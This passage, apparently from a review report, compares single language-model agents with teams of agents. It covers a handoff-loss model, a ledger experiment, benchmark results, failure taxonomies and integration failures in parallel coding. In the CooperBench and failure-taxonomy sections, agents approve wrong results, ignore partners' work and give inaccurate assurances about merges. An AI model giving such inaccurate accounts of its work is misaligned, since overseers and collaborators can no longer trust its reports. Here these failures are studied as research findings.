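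A single agent starts with a task statement of *c₀* tokens, and each step adds *k* tokens. By step *t* its context has grown to *c₀* + *kt*. In the simplest version of the model, log-loss rises in a straight line with context length *c*:

g(c) = g₀ + λc,

where λ is the extra log-loss from each additional token.

Now suppose a fresh agent does each step. Every agent after the first starts with the task statement and a summary of *s* tokens, then reads *k* tokens of new material, so its context stays the same size however long the job is. Each handoff adds a loss *h*, also measured in log-loss. Both systems get the same amount of thinking per step, and the basic formulas leave out the tokens used to write summaries.

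At step *t*, the single agent has k(t − 1) − s more tokens in its context than a fresh agent would. Multiplying by λ gives the extra risk it runs at that step. Adding this up over a job of *L* steps and subtracting the L − 1 handoffs gives the team's advantage:

D(L) = (L − 1) × (λkL/2 − λs − h).

The team wins when this is positive. The shortest job for which that happens, called the crossover depth, is

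L* = floor(2(h + λs) / (λk)) + 1,

where "floor" means rounding down and the result is always at least 2. The crossover comes earlier when each step adds more text or when accuracy falls faster with length. It comes later when handoffs lose more. If λ is zero, longer contexts do no harm and the team never wins, which agrees with the dominance results.

One agent per step is seldom the best way to divide a job. If each agent does *m* steps, it spreads the handoff loss over all of them, which costs *h*/*m* per step. But its context grows as it works, which adds an average of about λkm/2 per step. For a long job, the sum of the two is smallest when

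m = √(2h / (λk)).

Many small agents therefore work better when handoffs add little risk. If an agent's error rate barely rises as it takes on more steps, a few large agents are the better choice. Dividing the work into larger chunks can improve reliability even where giving each step its own agent never would, because a single handoff then avoids the extra risk on several steps.

The model does not require a second agent. A general assistant that writes itself a summary, clears its context and carries on incurs the same handoff loss and gets the same benefit. A firm could therefore get this benefit without giving each stage of the job to a differently specialised agent.

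### The formulas applied to a ledger

Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. This is the hypothetical job whose per-step failure rate rose from about 1% to 19% over 100 steps. The context starts at 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The log-loss of a step at a context of c tokens is g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c. Each handoff adds 0.02 to the log-loss, which is about a 2% chance of failure.

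For one-step agents, the crossover formula gives 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5, so the team starts to do better at 22 transactions. The best chunk size is √(0.04 / 0.002), or about 4.5 transactions per agent. Adding up the log-losses gives the chances of success below. All these figures are calculated from the assumed numbers, not measured.

| Transactions | One agent | A new agent for each transaction | A new agent every five transactions |
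|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16% |

The crossover at 22 transactions applies only to one-step agents. Agents that handle five transactions each overtake the single agent at about the eighth transaction, because they make far fewer handoffs. A comparison that gives every small step its own agent can therefore understate how well dividing the work can perform. Raising the loss per handoff from 0.02 to 0.05 moves the one-step crossover from 22 transactions to 52 and the best chunk size to about seven.

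### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen also ran a real version of the task with gpt-oss-20b, the small model from their earlier pilot. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000, and the model has to update the balance after every transaction. Deposits, withdrawals and percentage fees need only the current balance, but other transactions refer to earlier ones. A release returns money from an earlier hold, and a reversal cancels a deposit or withdrawal made three to twelve steps earlier. Both identify the earlier transaction only by its number, so the model must find the amount in its context or its notes. Filler text brings each transaction to about 400 tokens.

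The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the team, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next agent. The note had to contain the balance, every open hold and the amounts of the last twelve transactions.

Context degradation was much steeper than with the irrelevant text in the pilot. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% wrong when it was over 36,000. To measure handoff loss, Anchan and Sen had the model process twelve transactions in each of another 100 ledgers, then do the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. They repeated this with three limits on note length. The error rates below exclude fees, and the handoff loss is what remains after allowing for the shorter context.

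| Starting point | Average note length | Steps wrong | Handoff loss *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | No note | 5.2% | None |
| Short note | 137 tokens | 3.2% | 0.077 |
| Medium note | 183 tokens | 2.0% | 0.036 |
| Long note | 255 tokens | 1.8% | 0.015 |

Even the short notes led to fewer errors than continuing the conversation, which by then had reached about 6,200 tokens. Longer notes appeared to lose less. In the model, a note should get longer until one more token reduces the handoff loss by only λ, the penalty for reading that token. The longest notes did best, so these notes may not have reached that point. But the estimates are imprecise. With medium notes in the main setting, the 95% interval for the handoff loss is −0.10 to 0.18, so the real loss could be zero or several times the estimate.

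Anchan and Sen calculated from these measurements that the team should overtake the single agent at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. They then gave both systems the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths and counted how often the final balance was exactly right.

| Transactions | One agent | Five transactions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

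The difference at 20 transactions is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), while the other two are clearer. The model also predicted, to within nine percentage points, how often each system would get every non-fee transaction right and carry the balance correctly between agents. However, Anchan and Sen chose their method of analysis after the runs had finished, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

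Extra computation could explain part of the team's lead on short ledgers, where it generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes. At 100 transactions the two systems generated about the same number. The single agent read 2.0 million tokens per ledger, compared with the team's 0.2 million, because it reread its whole history at every step. It also hit the limit of 512 generated tokens on 5.1% of its calls, while the team almost never did. The team still led at all three lengths after excluding every ledger where either system hit the limit, but only 12 ledgers remained at the longest length.

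All three ledger lengths were beyond the predicted crossover, so the experiment supports dividing long ledgers but did not test whether one agent does better on short ones. It also used only one small model, and stronger models may lose less accuracy as their context grows, as the largest ones did in Sinha and colleagues' tests. If λ in the illustrative ledger were a tenth as large, the crossover for one-step agents would rise from 22 transactions to 202, and the best chunk size would rise to about 14.

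The task also made handoffs unusually easy. Reversals went back at most twelve transactions, and the notes listed the last twelve along with every open hold, so a correct note contained everything the next agent could need. Notes can rarely be that complete in professional work. For example, the agent that summarises the door specification may not know which late change will matter to the agent that checks the submittal.

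Even so, the team got 90 of the 100 longest ledgers wrong. Once a wrong balance was in the notes, a fresh context could not correct it, and later agents built on it. The team's error rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, mostly because the fees were percentages of balances that were already wrong. When the balance before the fee was right, the error rate was about 5% both early and late in the ledger.

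## Which kinds of task gain from several agents

A firm cannot use the crossover formula to predict whether its work suits a team of agents, because it must already have a figure for handoff loss to put into the formula. Experiments that run the same teams on different kinds of work are more useful, and they have found large gains on some tasks and large losses on others.

### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

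Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, ran the widest comparison. They tested their five arrangements (a single agent and four kinds of team) on six benchmarks, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This gave 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table gives success rates averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Type of work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
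|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for an entry-level analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Facts scattered over many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
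| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Kim and colleagues usually report these results as relative changes. On this measure, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher on financial analysis, and independent teams scored 70.0% lower on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%.

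Records of individual runs suggest why the two extremes differ. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe and crafted the wall from six blocks. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two assignments were unnecessary, since the recipe takes one step to find and every agent can see the inventory. For a question about a merger, by contrast, one agent read the news and regulatory announcements, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. An agent working alone went through such sources one after another and covered less.

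Extra computation may explain part of the finance gain. Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement had the same average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But their settings allowed a single agent at most 10 steps and a centralised team up to 45, and single agents averaged 7.2 turns while centralised teams averaged 27.7. Centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents but solved a third as many tasks per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The PlanCraft losses are harder to attribute to unequal computation, because those teams did worse despite having more steps available.

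### Tools, strong single agents and error amplification

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts the success rate from the model's general capability, the numbers of agents and tools, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. They identify three patterns in their results.

One claim is that coordination hurts performance more on tasks with many tools, because a team splits its budget among its members and each has too little left to work out a complicated series of tool calls. The raw results fit this poorly. Decentralised teams gained slightly on Workbench, which has the most tools (sixteen), while centralised teams lost 19% on Terminal-Bench, which has two. The effect is also statistically weak. Its p-value is 0.002 if all 260 configurations are treated as independent, but 0.205 after accounting for the fact that they come from only six benchmarks.

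The best-known pattern is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made it the title of the paper's journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The threshold comes from two terms of the equation. Adding agents changes the predicted success rate in proportion to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

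where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the small model GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to 35% in a centralised team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%.

The 45% threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing could be well above or below 45%. The second number is no longer statistically significant after the same six-benchmark correction (p = 0.105). The data also contain exceptions, such as OpenAI's models on financial analysis, which averaged 46.5% alone, just above the threshold, but 79% in centralised teams.

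The third pattern concerns error amplification, which Kim and colleagues define in two ways. For whole tasks, it is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

A = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single).

They also define it for traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did, as "how much extra computational work arises from inter-agent coordination failures". They estimate this from the tokens in the traces. The figures people usually quote use this definition. With a single agent set at 1, they are 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised.

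Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. For centralised teams the ratio was almost exactly 1. Independent teams therefore did not give 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents. A reader could easily get that impression from a January 2026 blog post by Kim and colleagues, which describes amplification more loosely, as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

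The ranking of the teams is still plausible, because an orchestrator can notice when two reports conflict, while an independent team has nothing to stop a mistake from reaching the result. The rate of errors in which an agent overlooked a fact established earlier was 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones.

The equation has limited use for forecasting, and a firm could not safely rely on it for its own kind of work. It explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, with only capability, tools and number of agents, explains 36%. The full equation still picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. It can do this despite the low R² because picking the best arrangement only requires ranking them correctly,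 and the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks. On three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the equation predicted every time that hybrid teams would be best for web research, and they never were.

### Who designs the division

Some developers let software design the team of agents. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six frameworks that do this with a simple alternative, in which one model answers the question five times and the most common answer is used. On science questions, software repairs and web research, the simple alternative usually matched or beat the automatically designed teams, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where one framework raised GPT-5's score from 33.9% to 38.2% at eleven times the cost.

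Many of the automatic teams had little real division of labour. Half of the 14 final designs from AFlow, a framework meant to find sophisticated workflows, ran a single prompt three times and combined the answers. Another framework, DyLAN, gives its agents expert roles, but a team that included a physicist, a chemist and a biologist got 53.4% of graduate-level science questions right, compared with 54.4% for a team of agents all called "assistant". A job title in a prompt is a weak form of specialisation because it gives an agent no document or tool that the others lack.

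Jwalapuram and colleagues suspected that these benchmarks might not suit teams of agents, so they built one designed to suit them. Each of its 588 problems gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. The model must work out the dates on which each investor could have reached a target profit, and then which investor could have done so earliest or latest. For each investor, it has to find the trades, calculate the profit so far, derive the price still needed and look for dates with that price.

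They also designed a team of agents for these problems by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors, targets and comparison rules. For each investor, an extractor finds the relevant trades and prices, and a calculator uses only that data. An ordinary Python program runs the investors in parallel, passes the results along and makes the final comparison.

| Model | Five attempts and a vote | Expert-designed team |
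|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% ($478) | 96.5% ($555) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.1% ($15) | 36.1% ($5) |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% ($170) | 22.6% ($245) |

The best automatic frameworks added only four to six percentage points to GPT-5's score, at about twice the cost or more.

GPT-4o gained almost nothing because it kept making mistakes in the individual retrievals and calculations. A problem with four investors and three steps for each has twelve steps that must all be right. If errors were independent, a 96.5% success rate on whole problems would require about 99.7% accuracy per step, while a 22.6% success rate would correspond to about 88%. Dividing the work lets a model handle one step at a time, but it cannot make up for getting one step in eight wrong.

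Dividing the work among agents explains only part of GPT-5's 39.5-point gain. The expert design also moved the handoffs and the final comparison from the language model into code, where they cannot fail in the same way, and its designers knew that every problem would have the same structure. A single agent with the same list of steps and the same program might have closed much of the gap. The result is good evidence that a carefully planned process helps, but weaker evidence that using several agents does.

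### Batches of separate clinical tasks

Unrelated tasks are the simplest to divide among agents. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, researchers at Mount Sinai gave language models batches of 5 to 80 clinical tasks, which mixed retrieving information, extracting values from text and calculating doses. Either a single agent handled the whole batch, or an orchestrator gave each task to its own worker agent.

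With 5 tasks, the single agent was 73.1% accurate and the orchestrated system 90.6%. With 80 tasks, the single agent's accuracy fell to 16.6% (about 13 correct tasks) and the orchestrated system's to 65.3% (about 52). The orchestrated system also used up to 65 times fewer tokens, probably because a single agent has to reread a growing record at every step, as it did in the ledger experiment.

No worker needed another worker's answer, so handoffs could lose little information. A firm with a general assistant could therefore get much of the same benefit by opening a new session for each task. But the orchestrated system's accuracy also declined. At 80 tasks, a third of its answers were wrong, so no hospital could accept them without checking.

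Separate agents also need good instructions. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* compared a team of agents with a single model at spotting warning signs in written descriptions of patients. A team whose prompts asked simple questions did not always beat a single model whose prompts drew on clinical guidelines. When the team's prompts also used the guidelines, it scored best with every model. Small and medium-sized models gained most, unlike GPT-4o in the investor test. One likely reason is that even a small model can judge a single warning sign if told exactly what to look for.

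### Does the 45% threshold still hold?

The evidence on newer models is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' follow-up on web research, GPT-5.2 started right at the threshold, scoring 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started lower and gained more, rising from 36% to 50% and from 34% to 48%. These results fit the rule, but the investor test does not, since GPT-5 started at 57.0% and still gained nearly 40 points.

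Yang and Shi's *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule directly in a preregistered study. Agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other.

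The rule correctly predicted that a team would do worse in all ten combinations where the single agent clearly scored above 45%. In the two where the single agent clearly scored below 45%, the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower. Yang and Shi had capped the tokens a team could generate, and running out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of the average loss over the 13 combinations. But removing the cap in the two low-scoring combinations let the team match the single agent in only one, where it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

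This team's orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database tools, which seriously limited the team. When the orchestrator ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only 25% of the time. A fix raised that to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with it. They did test a single agent that followed the same routine of planning and reviewing under the same token cap. In one of the two low-scoring cases, it scored 36.0% and the team scored 12.0%. The team's lower score in that case therefore came from splitting the work or from hiding the tool definitions from the orchestrator, not from planning.

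Yang and Shi also explain why a threshold can appear where none exists. Kim and colleagues had checked their rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with 20 tasks in each, and found that it predicted the direction of the best team's result in 15. Suppose that a single agent and a team would both succeed 45% of the time in the long run. If the single agent has a lucky run and scores 55%, the team seems to do worse, above the threshold. If it has an unlucky run and scores 35%, the team seems to do better, below the threshold. The rule looks right both times. In general, if the gain truly changes by *β* for each point of capability, a plot of measured gains against measured single-agent scores will have a slope of

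λβ − (1 − λ),

where *λ* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Even when *β* is zero, the slope is negative. In Yang and Shi's simulation of a check like Kim and colleagues', the rule was right about 60% of the time when capability had no effect at all. When they used each model's scores on the other companies' tasks to avoid this problem, the slope was still negative, but its interval ran from −1.51 to 0.68.

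A firm should therefore not treat 45% as a cut-off. A weaker version of the rule is safe. An agent that already gets 90% of a job right leaves a team at most ten points to gain, and coordination can easily lower the score by more than that. The newest models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and Yang and Shi used small and mid-sized ones, so neither experiment covers the leading models of late 2026. Those models will score above 45% on more tasks, but firms will also give them harder work.

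### What makes a task divisible

The kind of task explains these results better than any threshold does. The tasks that gained most had independent parts, so an agent could finish one part without knowing the results of the others. They also had little shared state, meaning few facts that changed during the work and that several agents relied on. Whoever divided the work knew beforehand what each part had to deliver and in what form. That form is the interface between the parts, and it must not change until the work is done.

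The investor problems meet all of these conditions. One person's profit does not depend on another's trades, the share prices never change, and each branch returns a list of dates. In Minecraft, every move changes the inventory that the next move depends on. A customer-service conversation has no stable interface, because customers reveal what they want one message at a time, and nobody can plan the parts in advance.

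A task's difficulty is separate from whether it gains from several agents. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and financial analysis (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42) scored almost the same despite their opposite results. However, the score partly reflects how much teams lost, so it cannot independently predict whether a team will help. The conditions above have a similar weakness because they fit results that researchers already had. A firm would still need to test a way of dividing tasks among agents on its own work.

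Better tools can relax the condition on shared state. Kim and colleagues found that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason once a team grows beyond three or four. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish their findings to a common datastore and cite one another's messages. The system kept improving as it grew to 128 agents, while other designs levelled off or got worse. A datastore lets agents look up shared facts when they need them, but they may still act on one that is about to change.

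### A quantity take-off and a design change

A quantity take-off is easy to divide among several agents. An estimator measures the drawings to find how much of each material a building needs, such as the number of doors or the area of plasterboard. For a ten-storey office, a firm could give each floor to a different agent, because the area of the partitions on the third floor does not depend on the fourth. The agents all need the same drawing scale, symbol key and measuring rules, such as whether to subtract door openings from wall areas, but these stay fixed and fit on a page or two. Each agent returns a table of items, units, quantities and sheet numbers, and a program adds up the quantities.

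Someone has to decide beforehand how the agents will count items that cross the boundaries between floors. A lift shaft passes through all ten floors, so the agents could count its walls twice where floors meet, or leave them out. Giving every such item to an eleventh agent would solve this. A larger risk is that the architect reissues some drawings halfway through. The drawings then become shared state that changes during the work, and the total may mix quantities from two versions of the building.

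Now suppose the owner asks for more cooling on the sixth floor, which requires a duct 150 millimetres deeper. The duct no longer fits under a steel beam. The mechanical engineer could make it wider and shallower, but that might displace the sprinkler pipes. The structural engineer could allow an opening in the beam, but the beam might then need strengthening. The architect could lower the ceiling, but that would move the lights. If a firm gave each trade to its own agent, every agent would need to know the others' choices before making its own. No one could fix the interface in advance, because the space available to each trade is what the agents would have to work out.

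Separate agents could still collect the facts, such as the depth of the beam, the routes of the pipes and the minimum ceiling height. One agent, or more likely an engineer, would then have to weigh the options using all of those facts. Once the responsible designers have approved the new positions, the work can be divided again, with separate agents updating each trade's drawings and schedules to match.

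## How parts that work alone fail when combined

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents adding features to Outlines, an open-source Python library. Each agent had its own copy of the code, and they could message each other. Agent A added two functions, register_filter and unregister_filter, and told agent B which lines they occupied. B rewrote a class in the same file and assured A that the merge "should combine our changes cleanly". The merge reported no conflicts, but B's rewrite had overwritten the region containing A's functions, and the tests failed when they tried to import one of them.

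An integration failure is a fault that appears only when someone combines pieces of work that are each acceptable alone. It mostly occurs when agents work in parallel, unlike handoff loss, which occurs when they work in sequence.

### How the pieces clash

The easiest clash to notice is a textual conflict, in which two agents change the same lines. Version-control software such as Git compares both versions with the original and flags those lines, but someone still has to decide what the combined version should contain.

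Conflicting assumptions can pass through a merge unnoticed. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds it up by storing a copy of each price it looks up, and makes the existing update function delete the copy when the price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, but together they leave the service quoting 100 after the price has fallen to 80, because the new function doesn't delete the old copy.

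An interface can also change while an agent is relying on it. In a test in Muku's *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), one agent replaces an invoice field in dollars with a new field in cents. A second agent, still working from the old version, writes code to total the invoices. The two files merge cleanly, but the code for the total does not work.

Duplicated work causes trouble when the two versions differ. In another CooperBench run, an agent warned its partner not to add a pattern for recognising one type of identifier, because it was writing one itself. The partner added its own version anyway, and the merge kept it. That version left out the curly braces around the identifier, and the tests failed.

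### The 2025 taxonomy of failures

Researchers usually describe such failures in terms from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), Cemri and colleagues identified 14 failure modes from 150 traces with help from expert annotators, and released a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

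| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
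| Verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; approving a wrong result |

The taxonomy first appeared in March 2025, so it is based on agents that ran on models older than GPT-5. Its categories are more useful than its percentages, partly because the percentages changed between revisions, as *Maat* (2026) notes.

Later work most strongly supports the verification category. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to three newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents approved a wrong result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. For the other two models, the gap between failed and successful runs was at least 40 percentage points. Misalignment between agents made up about a third of the failures. The most common single fault for all three models was repeating steps, a fault in the system-design category.

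*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes redid one another's calculations, but none went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, so a wrong claim could spread through a team unchallenged.

The individual failure modes are less settled than the broad categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built a separate taxonomy from 3,211 failed runs. Samples of 50 runs contained all of its broad categories, but some of its 26 detailed labels were so rare that only the full set contained every one. Taxonomies built from benchmarks also miss some failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes faults in a working agent system that set off no alarm and went unnoticed for hours to months.

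### Pairs of agents on one codebase

CooperBench measures how much worse agents perform in pairs than alone. Each of its 652 tasks asks for two features that can work together, although in 77% of tasks the reference solutions make conflicting edits to the code. In the paired condition, each agent sees only its own feature. Khatua and colleagues then merge the results, resolve simple conflicts automatically and run the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

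A single GPT-5 agent completed 315 tasks (about 48%), while two working as a pair completed 183 (about 28%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 tasks alone and 168 as a pair. Khatua and colleagues describe the pairs' success rate as roughly half the single agent's, but the pairs completed 42% fewer tasks with GPT-5 and 45% fewer with Claude. In a smaller trial of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

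Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not help them complete the task. With ordinary merging, GPT-5's success rate was 14% without messages and 20% with them. After the researchers resolved the simpler conflicts, the rate was 28% with or without messages.

In one case, two agents were adding settings to the same function in Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and who would edit what. One agent correctly turned case sensitivity off by default, but the other reported that it was on, and neither noticed the difference.

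Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work and its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. Broken promises accounted for 32%, and poor communication, such as unanswered questions, for 26%.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked for different developers and, in the basic condition, did not know about each other. In "contradictory" pairs of requests, the obvious solutions are incompatible, but a more careful solution can satisfy both. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code must use the same interface. The table shows the share of pairs in which the combined code met both requests.

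| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware but without messages | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

Most of the parallel agents' losses came from poor coordination rather than weak coding. When agents could debug with the tests, one agent with both requests solved 98% of the contradictory pairs, while two agents unaware of each other, each with the tests for its own request, solved only 38%. Across the parallel conditions, both halves passed their own tests in 58% of the contradictory failures. Nearly all of those failures produced a visible merge conflict. Complementary pairs more often failed silently. In 53% of their failures,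 the code merged but the halves disagreed on a name, a function's inputs or the data format.

Opus 4.8 communicated better than the older models in CooperBench. Its agents discussed the relevant shared code in 88% of contradictory runs and 76% of complementary ones. But they left about a third of messages unread, and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. Knowing both requests helped them decide who would change the contested code. When they named an owner for that code, 61% of runs succeeded, compared with 29% of the others, though agreement may also have been easier to reach on simpler tasks.

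The remedy that used the fewest tokens was to have two agents work in turn, with the second starting from the first one's finished code. This used about as many tokens as having them work at the same time, but it takes longer, and Mediratta and colleagues consider it impractical for hundreds of agents. The second agent can also undo the first one's work. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the share of handoffs with overwriting from 15% to 30%, apparently because agents mistook their partner's edits for failed attempts at their own task.

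### Tasks that each agent could solve alone

Coding tasks leave some doubt about whether a pair failed at coordination or at the code. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, reduced that doubt by using 32 puzzles that a single model can usually solve when it has all the information. They involve finding paths, answering questions about relationships, and assigning items under constraints. In the paired condition, two copies of a model each receive part of the information and must talk to reach an answer. Neither part is enough alone. The tax is the difference between the average scores,

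tax = s_solo − s_pair,

where each score runs from 0 to 1 and averages 50 runs. The single agent also gets one chance to revise its answer, which partly makes up for the several rounds that a pair's conversation allows.

More capable models lost less of their solo success when they worked together. The weakest of the 11 models lost about half of it, and even the strongest lost some. All of them lost the most on spatial tasks, where two agents may count from different corners of a grid and one misplaced step spoils the rest of the path.

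Sun and colleagues compared failed conversations with successful ones. In the failed ones, agents more often stated facts that neither had been given, didn't ask their partner for missing facts, answered before combining both views, and accepted the other's answer without working it out again. Adding an instruction against each of these faults removed a substantial part of the loss, so better prompts can recover some of it without a better model.

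The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but none of the leading models of late 2026, which probably lose less on puzzles like these. The results for Opus 4.8 suggest that more capable models still have the problem when agents start without knowing what the others are doing.

### How often integration fails

CooperBench and the study by Mediratta and colleagues both use tasks chosen because their parts would interact. Their failure rates measure how well agents handle a clash, so a firm cannot use them to estimate how likely a clash is.

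Xia and colleagues looked for clashes in ordinary work. They took 417 pairs of related changes from the history of Django, a Python framework for building websites, and had agents make both changes in each pair separately. They then counted the tests that passed with either change alone but failed with both:

Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|,

where F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with each change alone and F_AB is the set that fails with both. Only one of 834 runs had any such failure. An earlier count had been much higher, partly because the researchers had run more tests on the combined code than on each change alone, so they mistook faults in a single change for integration failures.

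They got the opposite result when they deliberately created clashes. While an agent wrote code that used the old version of one of Django's helper functions, they renamed the function, added a required input or changed what it returned. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short, accurate message describing the change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

Both results are plausible. The tasks that Xia and colleagues drew from historical changes seldom clashed, probably because developers had made those changes compatible while reviewing and merging them. These tasks therefore give little evidence of how often agents clash before anyone reviews their work, and the constructed tasks give none. A firm that gives its agents independent parts, such as separate floors in a quantity take-off, may rarely see an integration failure, but one that divides a design change among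 trades should expect more.

### Specifications and conflict reports

A firm could respond to these failures with better tools for detecting conflicts or with better specifications. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested both on 53 small programming tasks. Two agents based on Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of a Python class, a unit of code whose functions share the same data. They knew only the names and inputs of the functions. To make a clash likely, Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which pair each item with a key. A third agent then merged the halves. The percentages are average shares of tests passed.

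| What the merging agent received | Without a conflict report | With a conflict report |
|---|---|---|
| Names and inputs only | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% | 82.3% |

A single agent that wrote the whole class from the full specification passed 88.3% of the tests. When the halves were joined without a merging agent, the resulting class passed none.

The conflict report was useless with a minimal specification because it showed the merging agent that the halves disagreed but not which one was right. The full specification made that clear. For example, it included an instruction to add a job to "the job_listings list", so the version that used a dictionary had to change. The agent could then resolve the clash with or without a report. Adding reports lowered the score from 88.9% to 82.3%, and Chacón Sartori suggests that they may have drawn attention to small repairs when the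 class needed a consistent redesign.

The merging agent did as well as a single agent for a simpler reason. It had the full specification, so it could rewrite whatever did not fit, and would then be doing much the same job. The result shows that one agent with complete information can repair the damage, but not that splitting the work helped.

Giving the agents better specifications before the merge also helped. In a related experiment on 51 tasks, the joined halves passed 58.2% of tests when both agents had full specifications and 24.6% when they had only names and inputs. A single agent passed 88.6% and 55.8%, respectively. Some of that gap arose because only the single agent could see how the class set up its data. When Chacón Sartori showed this code to all the agents, the gap shrank to an average of 15.7 percentage points across the levels of detail. The two agents still had opposite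 instructions about lists and dictionaries, which real colleagues would seldom have, so the remaining gap probably overstates how much splitting the work usually lowers the pass rate.

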